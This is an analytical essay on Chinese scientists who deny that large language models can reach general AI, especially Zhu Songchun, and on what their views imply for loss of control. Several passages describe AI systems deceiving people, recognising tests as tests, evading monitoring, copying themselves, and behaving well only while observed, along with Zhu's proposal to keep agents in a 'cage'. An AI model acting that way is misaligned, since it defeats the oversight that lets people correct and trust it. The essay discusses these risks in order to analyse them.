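# Chinese scientists who deny that large language models can become general AI, and what they conclude about loss of control

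## Large models, general AI and the Chinese scientists who separate them

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and its Chinese counterparts run on such models. Many people in the AI industry expect improved versions to become general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, including unfamiliar tasks. Several prominent scientists in China disagree. Some think the approach cannot lead to general AI, while others think it can do so only in combination with something else, such as a robot body or a closer imitation of the brain.

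The disagreement matters for safety as well as for research strategy. Fears that AI will escape human control are usually about very capable systems, so a scientist who thinks large models will never be very capable may see little to fear from them. Whether that conclusion follows depends on exactly what the scientist denies.

### How developers train and scale a large model

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which over 100 experts contributed, describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called parameters or weights, to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers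 refine the model by giving it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct.

Reasoning models are large models trained with further reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. An agent is a model with extra software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, and pursue a goal over many steps.

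Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power. The "scaling law" (规模法则) is the rule of thumb that performance keeps rising as these grow. For years, scaling mostly meant larger pre-training runs. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, although larger pre-training runs still help. This makes the claim that "scaling will not be enough" ambiguous. A scientist who said it in 2023 was probably thinking of more parameters and more text. It is unclear whether a model that has since had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics is the old approach scaled up or already includes one of the additions critics were asking for.

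### What "general AI" means in Chinese and in English

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is looser than the English "AGI". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, gives three translations ("artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence") and cites the definition in the state-run *Economic Daily*, "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A system could meet that definition without matching people at most tasks. The choice of translation affects what English readers think China is aiming for. A translator for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used "general purpose AI" in one document, whereas the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* finds a consistent pursuit of AGI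 in the Party's papers.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), also at CSET, define general AI more strictly in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, as AI that equals or surpasses people in most mental abilities and can apply them to many different tasks. They avoid the abbreviation AGI because people associate it with emotion, consciousness and other features of biological minds, which general AI may or may not need.

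Chinese scientists do not agree on what "AGI" means either. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes academics and industry figures who understand the term in significantly different ways, and companies that have no single definition even internally. It includes remarks by Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), who complains that most people at companies use the term to raise funds. Zhu calls his own Tongtong the first AGI agent. Tongtong is a simulated child who began with toys on a desktop and now runs errands in a virtual town, and would meet few English-language definitions of AGI. So when Zhu denies that large models can become general AI, he may mean something different from what an American company promises.

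### Loss of control and takeover

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe scenarios, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They set aside the slower process in which people lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. A severe scenario could occur if AI systems had capabilities that could undermine human control, tended to use them that way, and had been deployed where they had the access and opportunity to do harm.

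The capabilities relevant to loss of control include pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles, deceiving people, recognising a test as a test, evading monitoring and copying itself to other machines. Bengio and colleagues define all of these by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. In this sense, a model deceives if its behaviour systematically produces false beliefs in people, whatever goes on inside it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Expert opinion on future systems ranged from finding loss of control implausible to taking the possibility of human extinction seriously.

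### Three claims that do not entail one another

People who doubt large models tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the models process correlations between words without grasping what the words refer to. The second is that the models will not become general AI however far developers scale them. The third is that general AI is a long way off. People who hold one of these claims often hold all three, but each needs its own argument.

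Even if large language models do not understand meaning, it does not follow that they cannot become general AI. General AI is defined by what a system can do, so a system that did most of what human minds do by tracking correlations would count, even without understanding. To conclude that large models cannot become general AI, one must also assume that some of the necessary tasks require understanding. That may well be true, but people disagree about it. A model's inability to become general AI would not show that it lacks understanding, either. A person with severe amnesia can understand a conversation but be unable to learn a new job. Similarly, a large model might understand what it reads but lack the lasting memory or the body that general AI turns out to require.

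The claim that large models cannot become general AI also does not settle when general AI will arrive, because other approaches could take more or less time. Zhu, the clearest example, rejects large models but presents a rudimentary general agent as already built. Hannas and colleagues largely side with the critics and see the matter as urgent, because China's work on other approaches may give it an advantage in a race to general AI. Someone who believes in scaling can still expect a long wait because data or energy will run short, and Bengio and colleagues count both among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. Whether models understand does not settle the date either. Models without understanding could become general soon if generality does not require it, and general AI may still be decades away even if today's models understand a good deal, because they may lack something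 else it needs.

None of the three claims is about danger, and the scientists who make them hold very different views of it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives two examples. Huang Tiejun of Peking University has kept his forecasts for general AI at around 2045, but he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control, a much milder concern than takeover, but he clearly thought control could be a problem before machines become intelligent.

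### "Cannot" and "not by itself"

Hannas and colleagues collected statements by leading Chinese scientists, made mostly in 2023 and 2024. The statements vary in strength, so grouping the scientists together as "critics" can obscure the differences between them.

Zhu, who is also dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, takes the hardest line. He compares the achievements of China's large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He argues that adding parameters to existing models cannot produce general AI because they are the wrong kind of system. Among other defects, he says, they lack a cognitive architecture, a designed arrangement of components such as memory, reasoning and goals. Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang), a former executive vice-president of Microsoft, comes close to this position. He endorses a view he credits to the American critic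 Gary Marcus, that the current technical route will not bring real intelligence however ChatGPT develops.

Zeng Yi, who directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, is less clear about whether large language models can become general AI. His team holds that people can achieve AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the structure and mechanisms of the brain and of evolution. This seems to imply that large language models cannot become general AI, but the statement dates from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and concerns worthwhile AI, which need not be the same as general AI.

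The scientists who say "not by itself" include several who build large models. Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua, the founder of the model company Zhipu and the designer of several Chinese large models. He thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go" and will continue to improve models, but that it does not guarantee general AI. He would keep the large model as the base and have researchers add what it lacks. He argues that human-level AI needs models that are "embodied in the world". He also expects neuroscience to help, because analysing how the brain works may inspire better designs, but unlike Zeng, he does not think that general AI based on large models has to work as the brain does.

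Huang Tiejun founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the first Chinese organisations to develop large models. He distinguishes three paths to general AI: models that learn from big data, embodied models that learn by reinforcement, and emulation of the brain. He expects success from integrating all three. He too thinks the scaling laws will continue to hold. He calls what large models get from their data "static emergence", in contrast to the new abilities a system generates by interacting with its surroundings. He wants future systems to take in input from several senses in real time.

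Xu Bo, who directs the Institute of Automation, set out a more detailed biological case in 2023 with the neuroscientist Pu Muming (Mu-ming Poo). They expect embodiment and interaction with an environment to help large models grow towards general AI. But they object that artificial networks, although inspired by biology, have grown by adding more neurons, layers and connections of the same sort, whereas the brain has many types of neuron, connects them selectively and divides its work among modules. Xu and Pu also question backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how much each connection contributed to an error, because it uses so much computing power. They suggest improving or replacing it with rules closer to biology. One candidate changes the strength of a connection according to the relative timing of the two neurons' signals. Another lets chemical signals in the network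 regulate how readily connections change, and a third uses separate rules for short-term and long-term memory. In the same year Xu co-authored a paper on a brain-inspired algorithm against catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

Zhang Yaqin (Ya-Qin Zhang), a former president of Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, argues that large models will not become general AI by themselves. He says they compute inefficiently and do not "truly understand the physical world". He also mentions "boundary issues", which Hannas and colleagues take to mean the difficulty of dividing Chinese text, which has no spaces between words, into tokens. He proposes combining large models with physical first principles and with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. Zhang is also a senior adviser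 to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, so his doubts about large models have not kept him away from work on their risks, though the role does not commit him to the report's findings.

The difference between the two camps matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer safety from their views. If Zhu is right, developers will never reach general AI by enlarging present models. Tang, Huang, Xu and Zhang's view implies that those models need only a few additions (bodies, memory and live sensory input), which many laboratories are already trying to make.

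### How the CSET study worked

The study behind most of these quotations appeared in January 2025. Besides collecting public statements, Hannas and colleagues looked for the same doubts in research papers. They searched CSET's database of scholarly literature, in Chinese and English, for papers from 2021 onwards that had primarily Chinese authorship and mentioned both general AI and large language models. They found some 35 documents this way and 43 more through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on problems that keep large models from generality, including faulty reasoning, hallucination (confident false statements), weak social intelligence and no grounding in the physical world. Hannas and colleagues concluded that "major elements" of China's AI community question whether large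 models can reach general AI, through greater scale or through added inputs such as video, and are considering or pursuing other paths. They recommended that the United States fund its own alternatives and watch Chinese research more closely.

The study establishes that some senior Chinese scientists hold this view, but it cannot show how common the view is. The expert picked the 24 papers because they fitted the theme, and there is no matching count of Chinese scientists who expect scaling to succeed. The sample also leans heavily towards Beijing, whose institutions supply 76 per cent of the Chinese affiliations, and researchers at Zhu's institute, BIGAI, contributed to ten of the 24 papers.

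Researchers can also work on a defect in large models without giving up on the approach. The 24 papers include one on more efficient ways to fine-tune large models and another on adapting them to specialised fields, both of which make the models more useful. Yang Zhilin, who co-authored a 2021 paper in the list with Tang, is now chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

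Part of the assessment is also out of date. Hannas and colleagues wrote when OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was new. They attributed its gains to heuristics and said the models still lacked a "reasoning engine". By July 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, reasoning models had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Hannas and colleagues did not ask the scientists about loss of control. They do mention the "inherent uncontrollability" of large statistical models, but in that passage they are concerned with the state's wish to censor output. The source they cite for it, the 2021 paper that Tang and Yang co-authored, is about steering the text that a model generates. A scientist's place in the study therefore does not indicate whether he is calm or alarmed about AI that escapes its operators.

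### Reading public statements from China

Nearly all the evidence about these scientists' views comes from speeches, interviews and articles, and politics affects what they say in them. Logogram points out that experienced figures in China generally do not voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But experts have considerable room to say what they think when the leadership has not yet settled on a position. Logogram also doubts that talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners, since most of it is in Chinese, on Chinese platforms and often before entirely Chinese audiences. It seems more likely that some scientists' statements are distorted by a wish to appear among the world's far-sighted technologists, especially if their engagement with AI risk is recent and thin.

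The scientists' professional interests are at least as strong a reason for caution. Tang's company sells large models. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that they are a dead end, and *AI proposals at Two Sessions* reports that he asked China's national political advisory body to make general AI a priority on the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era nuclear and space programme. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells security technology for AI systems and so benefits when customers worry about them. These interests don't make the scientists' arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the arguments than to the scientists' eminence.

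## Zhu Songchun: general intelligence needs a cognitive architecture and values

Zhu Songchun helped build the data-driven AI that he now thinks is a dead end. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996, and in 2005, at the Lotus Hill Institute in China, he created one of the first large collections of labelled images for training computer vision. He later led research programmes at the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in 2020 to set up BIGAI. These details come from BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, a reprint of a March 2025 feature in the journal *Science*. BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported the feature, so it is a good guide to how Zhu sees his work but weak evidence of how well the work has gone.

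Zhu's objection to large models starts from his view of intelligence. In *朱松纯两万字演讲*, the text of his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Zhu (2026) describes intelligence as coming from within an agent, whose values lead it to explore and create. He regards fitting a model to outside data as passive by comparison, and he does not think that more of it will produce this kind of intelligence.

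### The parrot and the crow

Zhu compares a large model to a parrot, which can mimic many words, and general AI to a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the real world. Crows in some Japanese cities, for example, put walnuts on the road so that passing cars crack them, and they do this without having been trained on a million examples. Unlike a parrot repeating the word "walnut", a crow that does this has to notice what cars do to hard objects and choose a safe moment to fetch the food. It also has to want the walnut.

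The parrot comparison goes back to an essay that Zhu published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. According to the *Science* feature, he discussed how statistical models, which include large language models, work like "stochastic parrots". That phrase became common only after Emily Bender and colleagues applied it to language models in 2021, so the wording may be the feature's rather than Zhu's. Still, the essay's date suggests that he did not invent his objection to compete with ChatGPT.

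Zhu's slogan for the alternative is "small data, big tasks". *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), a summary of a January 2025 interview, reports that Zhu wants China to use this approach to create general agents driven by values. Large language models instead train on an enormous amount of data for one narrow task, predicting text. An agent that understood how objects and people behave would not need to see every case, because it could work out what to do in a new one.

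The crow is a good example of flexible intelligence that needs little data in its own lifetime. But a supporter of scaling can reply that evolution shaped the crow's brain over millions of years, and that pre-training may do for a network some of what evolution did for the crow. Zhu could accept most of this. He would say that evolution gave the crow an architecture, and that more text will not give a large model one. The comparison shows that this kind of intelligence does not require huge datasets. Zhu needs another argument to show that huge datasets cannot produce it.

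He is also less hostile to big data than the slogan suggests. In the interview with Yuan, he counts China's large population as an advantage because it provides "massive data resources" for training models. The *Science* feature presents the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost chatbot of January 2025 as good news for him because it used so little computing power. But DeepSeek's system is a large language model, so it is evidence that such models can be cheaper to train, not that general AI needs a different design.

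### Brains in vats

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a brain removed from its body, kept alive with nutrients and connected to a powerful computer. If the brain's owner claims to be a brain in a vat, his words "brain" and "vat" do not correspond exactly to real brains and vats, because he has only ever dealt with the computer's inputs.

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, argue that large language models are in the same position as a brain in a vat because their words are connected only to other words. A model learns from text which words tend to go together, without any exposure to the things the words refer to.

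Microsoft researchers had claimed earlier in 2023 to see "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in GPT-4. Ma, Zhang and Zhu reply that much of this impression comes from the reader. People are so good at extracting meaning that they find it even in meaningless symbols, and they then credit the model with meaning they supplied themselves.

They also report a test in which a model began to repeat itself, changing little but the wording. They call this a "linguistic merry-go-round". It resembles a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up word after word without ever learning what any of them means. A model with nothing but words to go on would be expected to repeat itself, but the repetition is weak evidence that this model had nothing else. A 2023 model could also fall into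 a loop for more mundane reasons, such as the way the software picks the next token, and people who understand a word well also give circular answers when someone keeps asking them to define it.

*Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) summarises *Brain in a Vat* as arguing that large models lack interactive behaviour and the sensory input that comes with it, both of which general intelligence needs. Zhu returned to the comparison in his 2025 book *为机器立心* (roughly, "giving machines a heart", although 心 means both heart and mind). According to *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (Xiaojing 晓静, 2026), an interview with Zhu for the news service Tencent Tech, the book argues that large models can talk but do not understand the world because their words have no real connection to it.

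Putnam's thought experiment supports only part of Zhu's argument. The brain in the vat reasons as well as ever, but it lacks reference, the link between its words and the things outside. Strictly, the comparison therefore bears on understanding, not generality. A brain in a vat could presumably still prove theorems and write software, and it could act in the world if someone connected its wires to a robot. Zhu also has to claim that a system cut off from the world during its training will fail at some of the tasks that general AI must do. This is plausible for physical tasks, but harder to apply to models that also learn from images and sound or act through software tools, because they are no longer cut off in the way the 2023 argument assumes.

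### Why Zhu thinks scaling cannot reach the moon

In early 2024, Zhu compared large models to climbing Everest to reach the moon. Every step takes the climber a little nearer, but the route ends at the summit, and nothing he has learned on the way up will get him across the remaining distance. Zhu regards rising test scores in the same way. He told Xiaojing that large models have improved at generating language, holding conversations and using tools since 2023, and that people mistake gains in particular abilities for a sign that general AI is close.

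The comparison illustrates his view but is not evidence for it. If every improvement in large language models is just more altitude, no improvement could count against him. He needs a separate reason to think that improving these models will not lead to general intelligence.

Different animals have different cognitive architectures, Zhu told Xiaojing, and no amount of data or training will give an animal abilities beyond the limits of its own. He thinks large models are limited in the same way because they lack a stable model of the world, mechanisms for representing cause and effect, a system of goals and a structure of values. A model can still do very well on certain questions or complete a sequence of tool calls, but without these components he doubts that its abilities will carry over reliably to open environments, where nobody has arranged the problems in advance. He compares scaling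 to giving a student a large pile of exam papers before a test. The student may do well on the test, but the papers don't replace organised knowledge and the ability to think.

This is his best argument, and its weak point is the analogy between a species and a network. Evolution built much of what a dog's brain can do before the dog was born. The developers of a large model fix how its parts connect but do not decide what those parts will represent, so training might in principle produce a working model of causes and effects that nobody designed. Zhu assumes that it does not, or at least not reliably. In the July speech he says flatly that a large language model is a statistical pattern-matching tool without real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. Whether that is true of current models has to be tested by experiment, because the architecture argument cannot settle it.

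Zhu also argues against a position that few people now defend. He describes the scaling law as the claim that more data, parameters and computing power are sufficient for general AI, and says more and more people admit they are not. But according to Xiaojing, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also expect a great deal from better architectures, stronger reasoning and combining text with other media. Leading Chinese companies generally say large models are the most efficient technology available, but not the end point. Someone can agree with Zhu that size alone is not enough and still expect general AI to be a large model with additions, as Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun do.

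Zhu still considers large models useful as tools for conversation, writing and help with programming. He told Xiaojing that whether they can create value in industry is a separate question from whether they can lead to general AI. He is more doubtful about agents, which he thinks still have problems with accuracy, long-term planning, checking results, cost and responsibility that must be solved before agents can move from demonstrations into real production.

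### Three criteria for general AI

Zhu defines general AI more strictly than most people in the industry. He gave the same three criteria for it to Yuan in January 2025 and to Xiaojing in July 2026.

A general AI must be able to handle unlimited tasks, including ones its designers did not have in mind. It must also generate tasks for itself. Zhu uses the colloquial phrase 眼里有活儿, which describes someone who sees what needs doing without being told. Such a person walks into a kitchen, notices the dirty dishes and washes them. Finally, the AI's actions must come from values. It should know why it is acting, and what it should and should not do.

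The first of these criteria concerns the range of things a system can do, and the other two concern where its goals come from. A system that could do every office job better than any person, but only when told to, would not count as general AI for Zhu. It would count under the definitions that most American companies use, and it would change the world a great deal. So large models could become extremely capable even if Zhu is right that they are not on the way to general AI. He can also describe a simulated child as the first general agent, because she can meet the criteria about goals while being able to do rather little.

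### The CUV framework

To design and compare agents of this kind, Zhu describes each one by three components, C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and turns it into decisions. U is a set of "potential functions", which represent the agent's ability to understand and act on its surroundings, including perception, language and movement. V is a hierarchy of "value functions", which give the agent its motives. A value function ordinarily assigns a number to each situation according to how good or bad it is for the agent. An agent that can compare its present situation with others it could bring about then has a reason to act even without instructions.

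An agent is thus a point (C, U, V) in a space of possible agents. Two agents with the same architecture and skills can want different things, so they differ in V and occupy different points. An agent moves through the space as it learns. U changes when it acquires a skill, and V changes when it comes to care about something new. Zhu says that in real general intelligence the three must evolve together.

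In this framework, a task can arise without a request, whereas a large model in a chat window does nothing until someone types one. In one of BIGAI's test situations, an agent comes across a baby sitting on the floor and crying. The agent's abilities (U) let it recognise the baby's distress and guess the cause. If others' distress is bad according to its values (V), it has a motive to help, and the architecture (C) has to turn that motive into a plan, such as fetching a toy or looking for a parent.

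Zhu places this work in a scheme of five levels on which researchers can innovate: philosophy, mathematical framework, models, algorithms and execution. He thinks the industry competes almost entirely on the lower levels, on things like parameter counts, training techniques and speed. His own philosophy draws on the school of the Ming-dynasty thinker Wang Yangming, which holds that the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive. Zhu told Yuan that the mechanism of intelligence is "subjective idealism". For engineers, this seems to mean that perception should also work from the top down. When we look at a scene, we register where the objects are and infer what the people in it intend, and what we already know and want affects what we see. Zhu wants machines to do the same.

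CUV describes agents and does not by itself rule out large models. A large model has an architecture and abilities, and post-training makes it favor some outputs over others, so one could try to assign it a V on that basis. Zhu would presumably answer that a preference for answers people reward is not a value, because the model does not act on it unprompted. That may be right, but whether a large model has a V then depends on what counts as having values, which the notation does not specify.

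### The Tong Test and Tongtong

Zhu considers Alan Turing's conversational test of machine intelligence inadequate, since ChatGPT and similar systems can pass it. He proposes the Tong Test instead, named after the character 通 in the Chinese word for "general". It is inspired by the tests psychologists use to track infant development, and it assesses both abilities and values. The agent has to act in a simulated environment, so testers can see what it does as well as what it says. In the crying baby scenario, which is part of this test, the agent's response can reveal something about its common sense, its ability to read a social situation and its self-awareness.

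The test measures what a system does when nobody has set it a task, which question-and-answer benchmarks miss. But BIGAI developed the framework, the test and the agent that is supposed to do well on it, and a test that rewards self-generated tasks and inner values will favour an agent designed around them. Zhu accepts that a new approach has to prove itself, and he told Xiaojing that it should do so against public, systematic standards covering abilities from perception and long-term planning to social interaction and value judgement. He also complains that whoever sets the standards controls the story, and that rankings by parameter count, computing power or language tests hide the merits of other approaches, a fair point that also applies to his own test.

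Tongtong is a virtual girl who looked about three or four years old in early 2025. Zhu told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, in remarks that Geopolitechs published, that her surroundings have grown with her. She went from a desktop with toys to a room where she could walk, dance and turn somersaults. She then moved to a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, where she dealt with parents and grandparents, and later with a younger brother called Tiantian. After that came a kindergarten, and then the virtual town where she now lives. There she has to go back and forth between people to find out who is responsible for a problem.

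In March 2026, BIGAI presented version 3.0, with improvements in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence, at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology gathering in Beijing. At the same time it released TongBrain, which is meant to connect the general agent to physical robots. The institute has also developed its own operating system, TongOS, and a programming language, TongPL.

Accounts of Tongtong's progress differ. Zhu's *朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩* (2026), a speech from June, claims that her eight dimensions of ability have improved across the board and that she has reached the intelligence of a human child of five or six. Xiaojing writes more cautiously that *some* of her cognitive and behavioural abilities have reached that level, by the team's own standards. The difference is large because a machine can match a child in some abilities without having the child's general intelligence.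 A pocket calculator, for example, is better than a six-year-old at arithmetic. Zhu adds that Beijing's municipal government mentioned Tongtong in its work report for 2025, but that mention is not a test result, and it is not evidence about the version that BIGAI released in March 2026. BIGAI also decides what exists in Tongtong's world, whereas real five-year-olds cope with a world that nobody has simplified for them.

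Xiaojing suggested to Zhu that his approach might be an academic bet, since Tongtong is not yet a commercial success. He answered that people should neither reject an original approach because it lacks large short-term revenue nor assume it is correct because it is new. In the June speech, he says that industry agents built on Tongtong's technology already have demonstration uses in more than 20 fields, including elderly care and education. He also says that a simulator of an urban district, which uses data on about a million people, has helped with traffic congestion and emergency evacuation. These examples suggest that the technology is useful, but by the distinction Zhu draws for large models, usefulness is not evidence of generality.

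### General AI as an American narrative

In July 2026 Zhu appeared at the World AI Conference for the first time since 2019. His technical position had not changed, but he now put more emphasis on "social intelligence", which includes understanding rights and responsibilities, guessing intentions and reading between the lines. He calls it the last barrier to general AI and claims that every current large model fails at it completely, which others can test. According to a note in NetEase's *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), another copy of the speech, the editors prepared the text from what he said, so the exact wording may not be his.

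Much of the speech is about politics and money. Zhu had already told Yuan in January 2025 that a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in AI presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome. He argued that this narrative undermines their confidence and draws international capital to the United States. In 2026 he traces its origins to Donald Trump's election in 2016, when "America first" replaced globalisation, from which China had benefited, as the dominant story. The United States then needed a strategic anchor for its competition with China, he says, and found one in general AI, which progress in deep learning had begun to make look achievable.

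Zhu describes a trio of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington that all gain from the belief that general AI is close. Technology companies need funding, investors need a story about growth, and the government wants leverage in its rivalry with China. He thinks Washington tolerates the AI bubble because the United States will win even if it bursts. The country will still have the data centres, power grids, chip factories and engineers, just as it kept the fibre-optic networks after the dot-com crash. He says China amplifies the story by inviting American experts to its conferences to repeat what everyone has already heard from America. He also mocks investors for what he calls "Musk faith", and claims that Elon Musk has failed to deliver 80 per cent of what he promised.

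This may be why so much money has gone into large models, but it has little bearing on whether they can become general, because people with selfish reasons for believing something may still be right. The same goes for the fall in technology shares in the summer of 2026, which Zhu treats as confirmation of his earlier warnings. Share prices can fall because revenue has not kept up with spending, whatever the technology can eventually do. In the dot-com crash, which Zhu himself uses as a comparison, investors lost fortunes on internet companies, but the internet still went on to transform the economy. Zhu's account also serves a purpose, since he wants China to develop its own narrative about general AI, with its own questions and standards, and BIGAI would obviously benefit.

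### What Zhu has said about danger

In the July speech Zhu lists three misconceptions that he says companies use to attract investment. He also disputes two of them on technical grounds: that large models amount to general AI, and that scaling will produce it. The third is what he calls the "human crisis narrative", which presents AI as a threat that could exterminate humanity. He mentions the international safety summits, the new research institutes and the scientists who called for a pause in developing large models. He thinks such alarm has largely been part of some AI start-ups' marketing strategy, because a company that describes its technology as powerful and dangerous attracts capital and keeps its valuation high. His example is Anthropic, which he says declared its model Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release, used the resulting scarcity to attract investors and then prepared to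 sell shares at a valuation approaching a trillion dollars. He adds that AI safety and regulation do matter, but he objects to exaggerating the problem to the point of human extinction.

Zhu plays down the risk of extinction, but in this passage he offers only an explanation of why people talk about it, not an argument about what AI systems could or could not do. The explanation also covers only some of those people. A company might profit from calling its own product dangerous, but a pause in training would have hurt the leading companies, and signatories such as Huang Tiejun were not selling Anthropic's models. Elsewhere in the speech, Zhu takes Mythos 5 more seriously. He says that in June 2026 the American government made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to the model on national security grounds, and he concludes that advanced AI has become a strategic resource under state control.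 A model can be strategically important without threatening human survival, but if governments are right to treat it as a source of power, it is hard to dismiss its dangers as mostly a sales pitch.

The harms he discusses at length are social. In the June speech he warns that agents will replace factory and office workers, that universities are losing their hold on how knowledge is passed on, and that people are exhausting themselves in pointless competition. He also asks how people can keep their agency (主体性) as general agents become more capable, and how humans and AI can come to trust one another. These concerns are closer to a slow erosion of human control than to a takeover, and he treats them largely as a question of how people should live. He expects value judgement, social understanding and the search for meaning to become the core human strengths.

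He spoke about control more directly in 2023, on a panel with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is known for his warnings about AI. Russell asked how people could control general agents. According to the *Science* feature, Zhu replied that to prevent "potential threats from future AGI agents to humanity", developers could gradually loosen the agents' "capability and value space". He said they already do this with robots, confining them to a "cage" at first and then extending their permissions, and that self-driving cars now operate on certain roads. Once an agent has proved safe and controllable, he said, it can have more freedom. He added that people will be better able to control agents if they can explicitly represent the agents' cognitive architecture and understand how it works.

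In Zhu's framework, the cage is a region of the space of possible agents. Developers would allow an agent only certain abilities and values, and would enlarge the region as they gained confidence. To do this, they would need to find out what the agent's values are. The Tong Test could help, and Zhu told Yuan that it offers solutions to problems of safety and governance. But a test can only observe behaviour, and an agent that recognised the test could behave well until it ended. Zhu's better safeguard is transparency. If designers have written an agent's values as explicit functions, they can inspect them directly, which nobody can yet do reliably with a large neural network. How much this helps depends on how much of the agent remains explicit as it learns, and on whether its values stay as the designers wrote them, although in Zhu's own theory they should evolve.

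The *Science* feature acknowledges a further risk in his approach, which is that an agent that behaves like a human may behave badly, since not all humans are benevolent. It suggests that a general agent might also be able to understand other minds and follow the golden rule. Zhu goes further when he defines general AI for Xiaojing, saying that its behaviour must be aligned with human values and social norms. By that definition, a system that turned against people would not count as general AI, but it would be just as dangerous if it could handle unlimited tasks, set its own goals and act on values hostile to humans.

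In these statements Zhu says little about how AI systems might gain lasting power over humanity, but he does not deny that they could. In his answer to Russell, he accepts that future general agents may threaten people. His 2023 and 2026 statements are consistent if he thinks the serious danger begins with agents that have their own goals, a category from which he excludes large models. He does not draw that conclusion himself. If it is his view, the danger comes from the kind of agent BIGAI is trying to build, and the institute has already begun to move its technology from the simulated town into robots and workplaces.

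## Yi Ma, Pei Wang and Xu Yingjin: large models hold knowledge but lack intelligence

Zhu Songchun objects that large models have no proper architecture and no values of their own. Yi Ma, who works on computer vision and machine learning at the University of Hong Kong, thinks instead that they hold a great deal of knowledge but lack the means to correct it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, reached a similar view of intelligence well before ChatGPT. Both men first studied in China. Ma then made his career largely in the United States, where he was a full professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and he has kept a visiting post there since moving to Hong Kong around 2023. Wang earned his doctorate in Indiana and has spent nearly all his career in the United States.

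### Knowledge and the ability to correct it

For Ma, knowledge is what a system has stored about the world, and intelligence is the mechanism that keeps revising it. HKU-CDS's *Prof. Yi Ma Featured on Machine Learning Street Talk* (2025), an article from the school that Ma directs, describes this mechanism as a closed loop in which the system makes a prediction, compares it with what it observes and uses the error to correct its memory. Ma does not think that accumulating knowledge makes a system general, because any store of knowledge is limited and may be wrong. He considers the mechanism general because it works on any subject. By this standard, a newborn baby that knows little is intelligent because it can acquire knowledge, while an encyclopaedia full of knowledge is not.

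Once its training ends, a large model is closer to the encyclopaedia. It can accept a correction during a conversation, but its weights stay the same, and the correction is lost unless extra software saves it or the developers train the model again. One could object that Ma is looking at too small a system. A company that collects its model's mistakes and trains the next version on them runs a closed loop, although people still do much of the correcting.

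Ma also questions what large models can learn from text. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence [Professor Yi Ma]* (2025), an interview from December 2025, he points out that language is already the product of compression. Our ancestors learned how the world behaves through sight, touch and movement, and words encode a small part of what they learned. A large model treats this code as raw data and looks for statistical structure in it. Ma thinks it uses the same mechanism that animals use to build memories from their senses. He objects to the assumption that because this mechanism extracts knowledge from the senses, it must produce understanding when developers apply it to text. It may only help the model memorise and regenerate the text.

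This argument has a gap, because if words encode knowledge about the world, a system that compresses them well enough might recover some of it, as a historian can reconstruct a battle from letters. Ma acknowledges that what the models do with text is "not very clear".

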